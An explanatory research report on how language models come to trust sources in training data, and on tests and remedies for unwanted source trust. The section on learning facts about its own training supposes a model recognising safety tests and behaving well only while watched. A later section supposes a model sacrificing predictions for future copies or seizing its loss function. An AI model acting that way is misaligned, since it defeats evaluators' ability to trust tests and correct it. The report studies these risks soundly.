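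Krestnikov concludes that the training objective has no inherent "truth compass" in these settings. These small models had no other texts from which to learn the right arithmetic, whereas a large model might reject a false rule because it conflicts with much else it has learned. The experiment also had no source labels, so it shows how false claims can compete with true ones in training but not how a model comes to trust a source.

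### A false source that predicts well

A small invented corpus shows how repetition could make a source look useful. A storm causes a power cut in a town. An engineers' report blames the storm, and a blog blames sabotage by the water company. Ten other pages with no source label also give a cause, and seven of them are wrong. Those seven may all repeat one rumour, or each may give a different false cause.

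| | One shared rumour | Scattered rumours |
|---|---|---|
| Pages that blame the storm | 3 | 3 |
| Pages that blame the water company | 7 | 1 |
| Pages that give another false cause | 0 | 6 |
| Average loss if the model follows the report | 1.19 | 2.56 |
| Average loss if the model follows the blog | 0.64 | 3.22 |

The losses are for a model that gives a probability of 0.8 to the cause named by the source it follows and splits the other 0.2 equally among the remaining causes. The model predicts the other pages better by following the engineers' report when the rumours are scattered, even though most of those pages are wrong, and by following the blog when there is one shared rumour.

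One power cut would teach a model little about the blog. If the same pattern held for a thousand events, the blog would have the same kind of record as the reliable tag in the alias experiment. If the blog and the engineers then described a new event that no other page mentions, the model might absorb more from the blog.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, ran a similar test by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Two groups of invented newspapers gave conflicting biographies of each person. For some people, the training data also included biographies with no source, most of which agreed with one group. For the rest, it included only the two conflicting versions. The researchers then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions for this second set of people.

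When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the model favoured each group about half the time. As the support became more one-sided, the model more often favoured the newspapers that most of the extra biographies supported, even about people whom no other text described. This agrees with the TechNews experiment by Berglund and colleagues. The people were invented and neither version was true, so agreement with other text was enough to give a source influence.

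The same method could reverse a preference the model already had. Without extra biographies, the model favoured facts in newspaper style over conflicting facts in the style of a novel 63.9 per cent of the time. Extra biographies that supported both styles equally removed this preference, and a ratio of nine to one in favour of the novels reversed it. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates such preferences in the same way, because newspapers agree with other texts more often than novels do. They did not test this in pretraining. Their measure also compares only the probabilities of short statements, so it does not show that the model would use the favoured version in other tasks.

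Famous names made no difference in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, where the sources never disagreed, but the preference for newspaper style suggests that signs of credibility may matter mainly when sources conflict.

### Conspiracy theories, common errors and bias

Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn about conspiracy theories, common misunderstandings, and biases that are common or even dominant in society. Their concern is that each can have "consistent-seeming support from prevalent data".

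A conspiracy theory is like the shared rumour if its supporters repeat the same names, dates and motives. But a conspiracy site can gain a good record only by agreeing with most of the other text on the subjects it covers. Many such sites contradict encyclopedias, newspapers and one another, which should count against them. The danger is therefore greatest on narrow subjects that believers write about far more than anyone else does.

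Common misunderstandings are harder for a model to avoid learning because otherwise accurate sources repeat them. A model that has learned to trust an encyclopedia may also absorb the encyclopedia's few errors more strongly, as the experiment with 95 per cent accurate tags suggests. A page that corrects popular myths contradicts most other text about them. If a model's trust in the page depended only on its agreement with that text, the model would learn to discount one of its best sources.

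A source can be biased by what it leaves out. Suppose most articles about engineers describe men. A source that also describes mostly men will predict these articles better than one that describes the profession accurately. Every statement in the biased source could still be true, so checking single facts would not reveal the problem.

The fine-tuning results show that a model can learn to favour a source because it agrees with the majority, and that process doesn't require the majority to be right. No experiment has shown a model coming to trust a misleading source by accident in ordinary pretraining.

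### How current models use sources in a prompt

Most of the recent research on how models treat sources places the claims in the prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting claims about invented people, places and products. Each claim appeared in a table with an invented source, and the researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The models also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

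Repetition reversed these preferences, and the number of copies mattered much more than the number of people making the claim. When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's once, all the models favoured the user's version, with an average shift of 30 percentage points. Putting a second user's name on the repeated table raised the shift only to 34 points. When both users' names stood above a single table, the shift was 6 points, and the models still favoured the government's version.

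Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition reduced the problem, but usually not enough to restore the original order. For one 4-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning and an instruction to consider credibility together reduced the effect by up to 79 per cent. All these tests used forced choices between equally plausible facts, which are easier to measure than the open-ended answers people usually want.

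Models are worse at distinguishing between real news outlets. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* tested models on 132 such outlets and found almost no link between an outlet's reliability and its influence. When two outlets made the same claim, the models changed their answer more for the more reliable one only 51 to 52 per cent of the time. Larger and newer models were better at accepting claims that brought them closer to the truth, but no better at favouring reliable outlets.

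When asked to rate the outlets, the models gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with independent ones, so they had some idea of which outlets were reliable. But besides misjudging outlets, they only partly followed their own ratings, even though each model had just written its rating down and could see it while answering.

The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues set claims from very different kinds of source, such as a government agency and a random username, directly against each other. The discernment study compared news outlets with one another and set each claim against the model's own first answer. Models therefore seem to have learned broad differences between kinds of source but little about which outlets are accurate. Both studies also found that models give some weight to popularity, which could favour a misleading source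 with a large audience.

An accuracy record can also make models trust a source more on claims the record doesn't cover. In Guan's invented village, the five models that trusted the accurate forecaster more on natural explanations also trusted that villager more on other claims about the river, such as whether a ford had once been deeper, by 13 to 25 points out of 100. A forecasting record is hardly evidence for real religious claims, such as those about God and the afterlife, but the accurate villager's support still added 10.7 points in GPT-5 and 31.5 in DeepSeek-V3. It made little difference in four other models.

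Guan also found that models can trust a source more when it uses the vocabulary expected of it. Most models rated meaningless New Age statements as more credible when they were attributed to a spiritual leader than to a physicist. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics terms, most models favoured the physicist. People in the original experiment had favoured the physicist even with the New Age wording.

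These prompt experiments show that earlier training has taught models to associate credibility with certain kinds of source, since the agencies and newspapers in Schuster and colleagues' tests were invented. The association may come from pretraining or from later training as an assistant. None of the experiments measured what a model absorbs in training, and the association may not affect how strongly a model learns from a document.

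A model can compare two claims side by side in a prompt, but *The SMeL Test* notes that models often do not see several documents together in training, let alone several on the same subject. Repeating a claim in a prompt gives the model more text to copy from, while repeating it in training leads to more parameter updates. Both can favour the repeated claim, but the size of one effect doesn't predict the size of the other. Slocum and colleagues' models could recognise a document as false when they saw it in a prompt and still come to believe it through training.

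### Learning facts about its own training

Trust in accurate sources could also create risks. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think implicit meta-learning is a plausible way for models to come to believe true facts about the world, including how developers train models. This could contribute to situational awareness. Berglund and colleagues call a model situationally aware if it knows in detail how developers build and test models like it, can recognise which stage of that process it is in, and knows that these facts apply to itself. To illustrate the last condition, they imagine the actor Brad Pitt with amnesia. He reads that Brad Pitt needs daily medicine but doesn't look for any because he doesn't know that he is Brad Pitt.

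A model could learn about a safety test from published papers and code, recognise the test when it takes place, and use what it learned to pass. If the model also had harmful goals and could plan ahead, it might behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

Some evidence supports parts of this path. In one of Berglund and colleagues' experiments, GPT-3 was trained on some documents that described a company called Latent AI as the maker of the Pangolin chatbot, and on others that described Pangolin as answering in German. The researchers then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would answer a question, without mentioning Pangolin or German. The model had some success at such tasks, though it again needed many paraphrases of each description. Fine-tuned models could also describe the behaviour their training examples had taught them, in research that *Out-of-Context Abduction*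 cites.

Newer evidence shows that texts about AI can affect how a model acts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They described situations to the models, such as designing a successor, and asked them to choose between a safe action and a harmful one that would help with many goals. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any training as an assistant. The researchers generated extra documents only for the situations behind the first set of questions.

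| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

After assistant training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. The harmful documents had a weaker effect, which did not extend to the second set of questions. After assistant training, the model trained on those documents did better than the model trained on ordinary text.

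Tice and colleagues explain their results as a kind of self-fulfilling expectation, in which a model learns how AI systems behave and acts accordingly. But the model could choose an action because it associates that action with the words "AI assistant", without knowing that it is in a test. More importantly for learned data-weighting, the experiment did not vary the source of the documents. Models can learn facts about AI through ordinary repetition, so learned trust in research papers would at most speed up an existing process, and no one has measured whether it does.

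### Reasoning that could make a model act for later outcomes

Models may also learn principles of reasoning from texts that describe those principles. Krasheninnikov and colleagues are particularly concerned about functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for every system that runs the same decision procedure, including copies of itself.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how functional decision theory differs from more familiar reasoning. Two exact copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Whatever the other does, each gets more by defecting, so an agent that considers only the effects of its own action will defect. An agent that follows functional decision theory reasons that its copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates. Its copy does too, and both do better than if both had defected.

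The paper applies this to language models trained only to predict the next token. Such training is myopic, because the loss on one example doesn't depend on later examples. However, the model that handles the next example will be almost a copy of the one that handles this example. If the model had adopted functional decision theory, it might make a slightly worse prediction now to make later examples easier to predict.

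Suppose the usual loss is 1.0, and an answer would add 0.2 to the current loss but reduce the next one by 0.5. A myopic system would never give this answer, so its loss would stay at 1.0. If every copy gave it, the loss on each example after the first would be 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. A system trained only on immediate predictions would then be acting to improve later results.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
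| The model learns what functional decision theory recommends | Likely if the training data explain it |
| The model follows the theory when the prompt doesn't mention it | None for this theory, some for simple behaviours such as answering in German |
| The model cooperates with systems like itself | Some, from experiments with prompts |
| The model accepts a worse result now to help a later copy | None |
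| The habit survives further training | None |

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signs of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. It measures similarity partly by how often two systems agree on multiple-choice questions about decision theory, including a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. The finding gives some support to the third step, but a model could cooperate with a similar system for many reasons, such as imitating friendly human behaviour. Cooperating with a system described in the prompt is also very different from giving up accuracy during training to help a future version.

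Training itself works against this habit. In the numerical example, the 0.5 benefit comes from what the previous copy did, and the current copy receives it regardless of its own answer. Giving the answer still carries a penalty of 0.2, so each training step would push the model away from it. The habit could persist only if this pressure were weak or if something that came with the habit improved predictions.

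In ordinary pretraining, the model also cannot make later examples easier, because the developers have already collected the text. The argument applies only to a system whose outputs change its future data. The paper's present-day example is a recommendation system that manipulates its users, perhaps to make their choices more predictable. The paper suggests that a far more capable system might seize control of its own loss function.

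Learned data-weighting also seems unlikely to favour texts about functional decision theory, because it favours texts that help to predict other texts, and most writing about human choices does not describe people who reason about copies of themselves. A model could learn to explain the theory accurately without following it, as it can with many other theories. Developers who use reinforcement learning may already reward a model for results many steps ahead, so the model could pursue later outcomes without adopting this theory. The argument therefore matters most for systems that people consider safe because they have only learned to predict the next token.

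## How to detect and limit learned trust in sources

A developer has to test a trained model to find out which sources it has learned to trust, whether that trust arose by accident or by design. The most direct method is a tag-swap test, which exchanges source labels while holding the text fixed. Swapping labels during training measures how much they affect what the model learns, while swapping them in the prompt measures how much they affect its use of the text it can see. Researchers have published a prompt-level test, but nobody has reported a training-time test with real source labels such as web addresses.

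### Exchanging labels during training

A training-time test needs a copy of the model, the labels under suspicion and several hundred new, harmless claims, such as the main exports of invented villages. The claims should be about equally plausible and absent from earlier training, so that the model has no other reason to accept or reject them. The test could have five steps:

1. Divide the claims at random into four groups and make four copies of the model.
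2. Train one copy on all the claims. One group carries the trusted label, another the distrusted label, another a label the model has never seen, and the last no label.
3. Train the other copies on the same text in the same order, but rotate the labels so that every claim appears once in each condition.
4. Ask every copy about every claim, with no label in the question.
5. For each claim, subtract the score under the distrusted label from the score under the trusted one, then average the differences.

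Each claim serves as its own comparison, so an unusually memorable village can't bias the result towards either label. The labels should have similar lengths and formats, because a model may react to a string for reasons unrelated to the label's record. Schuster and colleagues had to control for models' preferences for particular tokens and answer positions in their prompt experiments, and this test needs the same care. If resources allow, a developer should also run the test on a model whose earlier training assigned the labels at random. If the gap appears there too, the labels' record can't be the cause.

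These invented numbers illustrate how to read a result. The last row covers extra claims that no copy trained on.

| Label on the claim in training | Direct questions right | Related tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 52% | 31% |
| Never seen | 49% | 30% |
| None | 48% | 30% |
| Distrusted | 38% | 27% |
| Claim absent from training | 12% | 20% |

The trust label had about the same proportional effect on direct questions and related tasks. Because the model gets some answers right by guessing, this comparison uses how much training raised the score. On direct questions, the gain was 40 points under the trusted label and 26 under the distrusted one, a ratio of 0.65. On related tasks, the gains were 11 and 7 points, a ratio of 0.64. The gap between the labels is wider on direct questions (14 points, compared with 4) because training raised those scores more, so it does not show that the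 label affects recall more than use. A fuller test would add the other measures of belief depth, such as whether the claim survives a challenge.

Of the 14-point gap, 11 points lie between the never-seen label and the distrusted one, so this model has mostly learned to discount a bad source. Without the never-seen label for comparison, a developer might conclude that the model gives a good source more weight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues got their most puzzling result from a never-seen label.

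With 400 claims and one direct question about each, the 14-point gap has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the answers are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 3-point gap between the trusted and never-seen labels could easily be noise, and reducing its standard error to 1.5 points would take about 2,200 claims. Results also vary between training runs, so the developer should repeat the whole test with new claims and random seeds.

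The test has several limitations. It can examine only labels that somebody thinks to exchange, and it can't exchange a cue such as writing style without changing the text. A result about village exports might not hold for accusations of fraud, or for claims that thousands of pages repeat. The test also uses brief fine-tuning, which may not reproduce how the model weighted sources during pretraining.

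### Exchanging labels in the prompt

In September 2026, Su, Yang and Zhang introduced TRUSTSWAP, a prompt-level test for fact-checking models, in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*. The model reads a claim and several pieces of evidence, each with its source's name and a label for the source's reliability. It outputs a verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), its confidence and whether it needs to search for more evidence. The researchers then swap the high and low labels, change nothing else and run the model again. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so only the labels can cause a difference between the two runs.

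Su and colleagues say that evidence should decide a model's verdict, while source labels should affect only its confidence and search. They tested five models on 1,584 claims from three data sets, swapping the labels and counting a changed verdict only when the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the swap. Confidence and search each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. But the swap also changed 4 to 23 per cent of confident verdicts in the Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 16 to 50 per cent in Veri-R1, an earlier fact-checker trained by reinforcement learning.

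Most of these changes were to or from "not enough information". In one example, two pages from the US immigration agency's own site gave figures supporting a claim that the agency had removed thousands of gang members. When the pages' reliability labels changed from high to low, the model's verdict changed from "supported" to "not enough information". That could be defended as caution, but switches between "supported" and "refuted", which made up 13 to 40 per cent of the changes in the main setting, are harder to defend. In the 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning, 74 per cent of these switches involved evidence with highly rated sources and no low-rated ones, so the swap lowered all the highly rated sources together. Su and colleagues conclude that weighting evidence by reliability can't explain such switches. Their argument is mostly convincing, although some sets of evidence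 could also have included medium-rated sources, which would have ranked above the lowered ones after the swap.

A prompt that told the model the rule did not help; it raised the rate of verdict changes in 14 of 15 comparisons. However, the prompt also advised the model to search further when it had only low-rated evidence, and in the example the researchers examine, almost all the extra changes were to or from "not enough information".

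Reinforcement learning sometimes made the models more sensitive to labels, even though trust was not part of the reward. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate of verdict changes rose from 10.5 to 15.0 per cent. The whole increase came from changes involving "not enough information", while switches between "supported" and "refuted" fell from 4.2 to 2.6 per cent. The model therefore probably did not learn to link low ratings with false claims, although it could have, because every training claim with a low-rated source was false.

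TRUSTSWAP tests how a model responds to a label it can see. A model that passes could still learn more from text with a trusted label during training, and one that fails could learn equally from all text. Models that learned from documents despite their disclaimers illustrate the second possibility.

### Looking for traces inside the model

If a developer doesn't know which label or claim to test, model diffing, which compares a model before and after a stage of training, can help to find out what the model learned. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this using only the two versions of the model and 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. They ran both versions on the samples and averaged the difference in internal activity over the first few tokens. They then translated this difference into words, and also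 added it to the fine-tuned model's activity to see what the model would write.

For a model trained on false baking advice, the method produced words such as "Culinary" and made the model write about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist. The team gave such results to an AI agent, which could also put five prompts to both versions of the model. Across 33 fine-tuned models, the agent identified the broad subject of the training in 91 per cent of cases. The best agent without these results did so in 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the results was less successful at identifying details, with a grade of at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 per cent of the models.

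The method reveals what the training data said but not where it came from. It also depends on the data having one subject. Adding one web page for every ten generated documents made the traces much weaker, and with equal numbers of both, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. A few false statements under a trusted label in a large, mostly accurate collection would be even harder to find this way.

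Newer methods do better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the scores that the two versions give to every possible next token. For token v after text x, they calculated

Δᵥ(x) = (score from the fine-tuned model) − (score from the original model)

and listed the tokens that most often had the largest increases. This found more relevant tokens than Minder and colleagues' method at every mixture tested, including two web documents for each fine-tuning document. On models with deliberately added biases, it found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

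One of their results comes closer to identifying a source. For a model trained on false claims about cakes and computer code, they sorted the tokens into groups. One group was almost entirely word fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings of the generated training documents. The model had kept a trace of the documents' format as well as their subjects. This could help an auditor recognise where text came from, but it doesn't show that the model trusted text in that format more.

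Comparing models on ordinary web text may also miss learned trust that only takes effect when the label is present. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the activation-difference method was tested on narrow fine-tuning, not on behaviour set off by a trigger. An auditor who suspects a particular label should therefore also compare the models on text that carries it.

Models can also carry traces of when they learned something. In *Fresh in memory*, a September 2025 paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, probes distinguished names from the first and last training stages with about 90 per cent accuracy. Adjacent stages were harder to tell apart. The method requires the model's internal activity on questions about the names, and a set of names whose training stage is known. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5 models, and probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model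 reached about 85 per cent accuracy.

Such a probe could help an auditor check whether a group of suspicious facts entered the model late, for example with a new supplier's data. But training on one stage for 15 passes instead of five also made the names in that stage look more recent, so the probe partly measures repetition rather than recency. It also can't distinguish two sources whose texts the model learned at the same time, as usually happens when developers shuffle their data.

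Training a probe to recognise the source instead of the date wouldn't necessarily solve this, because probes for the tags failed in the standard version of the random-tag experiment even though the tags affected learning. So an auditor who can't read the source from the model's activity can't conclude that the source had no influence.

### Tracing an answer to training documents

Influence functions aim to identify the training documents behind an answer. For a document d and a question q with its answer, they estimate how the loss on q would change if the developer retrained the model without d. In the notation used for effective weights, the score is

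I(d, q) = g(q) · H⁻¹g(d)

where H is the Hessian of the average training loss. A large positive score predicts that the model would do worse on q without the document. If H⁻¹ is left out, the score is the dot product of the two gradients, so it measures the document's effective weight at the end of training. Computing H⁻¹ exactly is impossible for a large model, and the available methods differ mainly in how they approximate it.

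Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three of these methods against a known answer. They trained small GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", they trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences that mentioned both Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one of the two names if that name was fairly rare. They then kept the facts that only the first model had learned and checked whether the methods gave a high rank to the sentences that mentioned both names.

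Of the ten highest-ranked sentences for a fact, at most 35 per cent contained both of the fact's names for a model trained on a mixed collection, and at most 26 per cent did for one trained on Wikipedia. With one method on Wikipedia, 66 per cent of the top sentences contained only one of the two names. The methods did better on some grammatical patterns, reaching 86 per cent on sentences with "there are". Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, probably because the researchers scaled all gradients to the same length.

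The other sentences may still have had an effect. A model can learn part of a fact from many pages that mention only Paris, and the Wikipedia model could still reproduce most of the facts it had learned after the sentences stating them were removed. The poor scores may partly reflect how models learn facts. Either way, someone trying to find out why a model repeats an accusation might get a list of pages that only mention the accused company.

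The results for larger models are similar. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another 2025 study, one of the methods they tested was worse than ordinary keyword search at finding documents that state a fact.

Other methods start from text the model has generated. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjust the model towards and away from that text, then measure how the loss changes on the training data. They can score pieces of text of any size, so an auditor could in principle score a whole website instead of one page. The choice of method can also affect the conclusion, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training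 Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

Even a perfect ranking would only show which documents mattered, not whether they mattered because of their labels. To test that, an auditor could score the same document twice, once with each label. The difference between the scores would estimate how much the label changes the document's effective weight, without retraining. The auditor should keep the gradients at their full length, because length is part of the effective weight. Nobody has reported this test either. Its best use would be to choose labels for the full tag-swap test.

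### Precautions tested on learned trust

A developer who finds unwanted trust in a source could try several remedies. The tag-swap test could measure the effect of any of them by comparing models trained with and without it. So far, only two of the remedies below have been tested on learned trust itself.

| Measure | What researchers tested it on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised labels | Learned trust in random tags | Loses the benefits of labels |
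| Larger batches | Learned trust in random tags | Weaker learning overall |
| Trust-swap augmentation | Labels in a fact-checker's prompt | Twice as many sampled answers |
| Final phase without labels | General test scores | No labels in the last part of pretraining |
| Separate signal channel | Control of topic and style | A new kind of model, trained from scratch |
| Records of who assigned labels | No known experiment | Record-keeping and checks |
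| Filtering | Knowledge about biological threats | Loss of useful text |

A model can only learn to trust a label that helps predict whether text is true. In the random-tag experiment, half the definitions with each tag were true, and the model treated the two tags alike. A developer could recreate this by assigning labels to documents at random.

Randomising only some of the labels may not be enough. Suppose there are two labels, which are right in a share α of cases, and the developer replaces the labels on a share r of documents with random ones. Half of the replacements will be right by chance, so the share of correct labels becomes

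α′ = (1 − r)α + r/2

If α is 0.95 and the developer randomises half the labels, α′ is still 0.725. That may leave most of the effect in place, because the model in the TechNews experiment still strongly favoured a source that was right three times in four. Randomising nine tenths of the labels would lower α′ to 0.545.

Removing labels from a random half of the documents, by contrast, leaves the remaining labels as accurate as before, so the model can still learn what they mean, but from fewer examples. Removing every label eliminates that cue, but the model may still recognise the source by its style, as the preference for newspapers over novels showed.

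Randomising labels also removes their benefits, such as faster pretraining and steerable output. More importantly, a model trained with random labels can't learn to discount a source that really is bad. Randomising therefore suits labels that the developer doesn't want to influence belief, such as the name of a data supplier.

Larger batches weakened the tag effect, but they are a poor remedy because the model also learned less overall. The effect disappeared only when each training step used the whole data set, which is infeasible in pretraining. Developers also often raise the learning rate when they increase the batch size, which would bring the effect back if the penalty on disagreeing gradients causes it.

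### Precautions tested on other problems

Su and colleagues propose trust-swap augmentation to reduce the verdict changes they found. During reinforcement learning, the model sees each claim once with its original labels and once with the high and low labels swapped, and the correct verdict stays the same. In the 4-billion-parameter model, this reduced verdict changes in four of six settings, by 7 to 35 per cent. In the main setting, the rate fell from 8.9 to 7.8 per cent. Accuracy did not fall, and the model's confidence and search requests still responded to the labels. The benefit also held when the researchers removed all the labels, a change the model had not seen in training.

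However, serious problems remain. The method reduced changes to and from "not enough information" but not switches between "supported" and "refuted". In the main setting, 29 claims had changed verdict in at least four of five ordinary training runs, and all 29 still changed in at least some runs with the new method. The method had no detectable effect in the 8-billion-parameter model. Su and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used a learning rate four times lower for the same number of steps.

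A developer could do the equivalent in pretraining by showing the model each document under both labels. Both labels would then accompany the same mixture of true and false statements, which would have much the same effect as randomising the labels. It would also double the number of documents, unless the relabelled copies replaced some of the existing repetitions.

A final training phase without labels, as in MeCo, helps a model work when users don't supply a web address. It would also keep labels from affecting what the model absorbs during that phase. But it may do little about trust or beliefs the model has already acquired. In the random-tag experiment, the difference between the two sources still appeared even though the questions contained no tags. The traces of training order also survived mixed training, which suggests that further training doesn't automatically erase a distinction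 just because it is no longer useful. One could check this by running the tag-swap test before and after the label-free phase.

Labels inside a document are also easy to forge, since anyone can type a trusted web address at the top of a page. A separate signal channel like the one Castillo and colleagues built would prevent this if the document's text could not affect the signal. They derived their training signal from that text, so a developer using the channel for source labels would have to derive the signal from records of where the document came from instead. Their design also needs a second network as deep and wide as the one that writes the text. A channel can only guarantee that a label is genuine, so it would not protect against false statements that a trusted site published, and if genuine labels are more accurate, the model might learn to trust them more.

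Any system of labels also needs records of who assigned each label, when and by what rule. Su and colleagues note that labels can be wrong or outdated, and their test assumes that an attacker can change a label without touching the text. A developer could guard against such tampering by storing a cryptographic hash with each label, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the document or the label. The record should also separate a site's own articles from readers' comments. Other fields already use such checks, but no experiment seems to have tested whether they limit learned trust. They would mainly help people find out what went wrong, and even a perfect record that a newsletter published an accusation would not show whether the accusation is true.

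The most drastic precaution is to remove a source or subject from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2026, first released in 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this with knowledge that could help someone create biological threats. To see whether the effect would last, they fine-tuned the filtered models on 300 million tokens of research papers on the subject. According to EleutherAI's account of the work, all the models improved on a test drawn from such papers, but the filtered models remained noticeably worse than the unfiltered ones. The researchers expect filtering to slow down people who have little data, but not to withstand unlimited training.

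This is good evidence that leaving material out of training can keep a model from learning it, which goes further than teaching the model to discount a source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also suggest removing descriptions of how developers test and monitor models if there are concerns that a model might exploit them. But filtering out an unreliable source also removes its accurate pages. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) investigates whether this drawback is greater for developers with a lot of computing power.

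Filtering also works less well when the unwanted trait doesn't come from a recognisable set of documents. In a July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers used several methods to find the fine-tuning data behind broad behaviours. Removing the data they identified often changed the behaviour less than removing data at random, possibly because many documents each contribute a little.

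Trust in a source could be spread out in the same way. A model might learn to trust the newsletter from thousands of ordinary pages that confirm its sales figures, and none of those pages would look suspicious or contain anything false. Removing the newsletter would prevent the model from absorbing its accusation, but the developer would have to know beforehand which source to remove.
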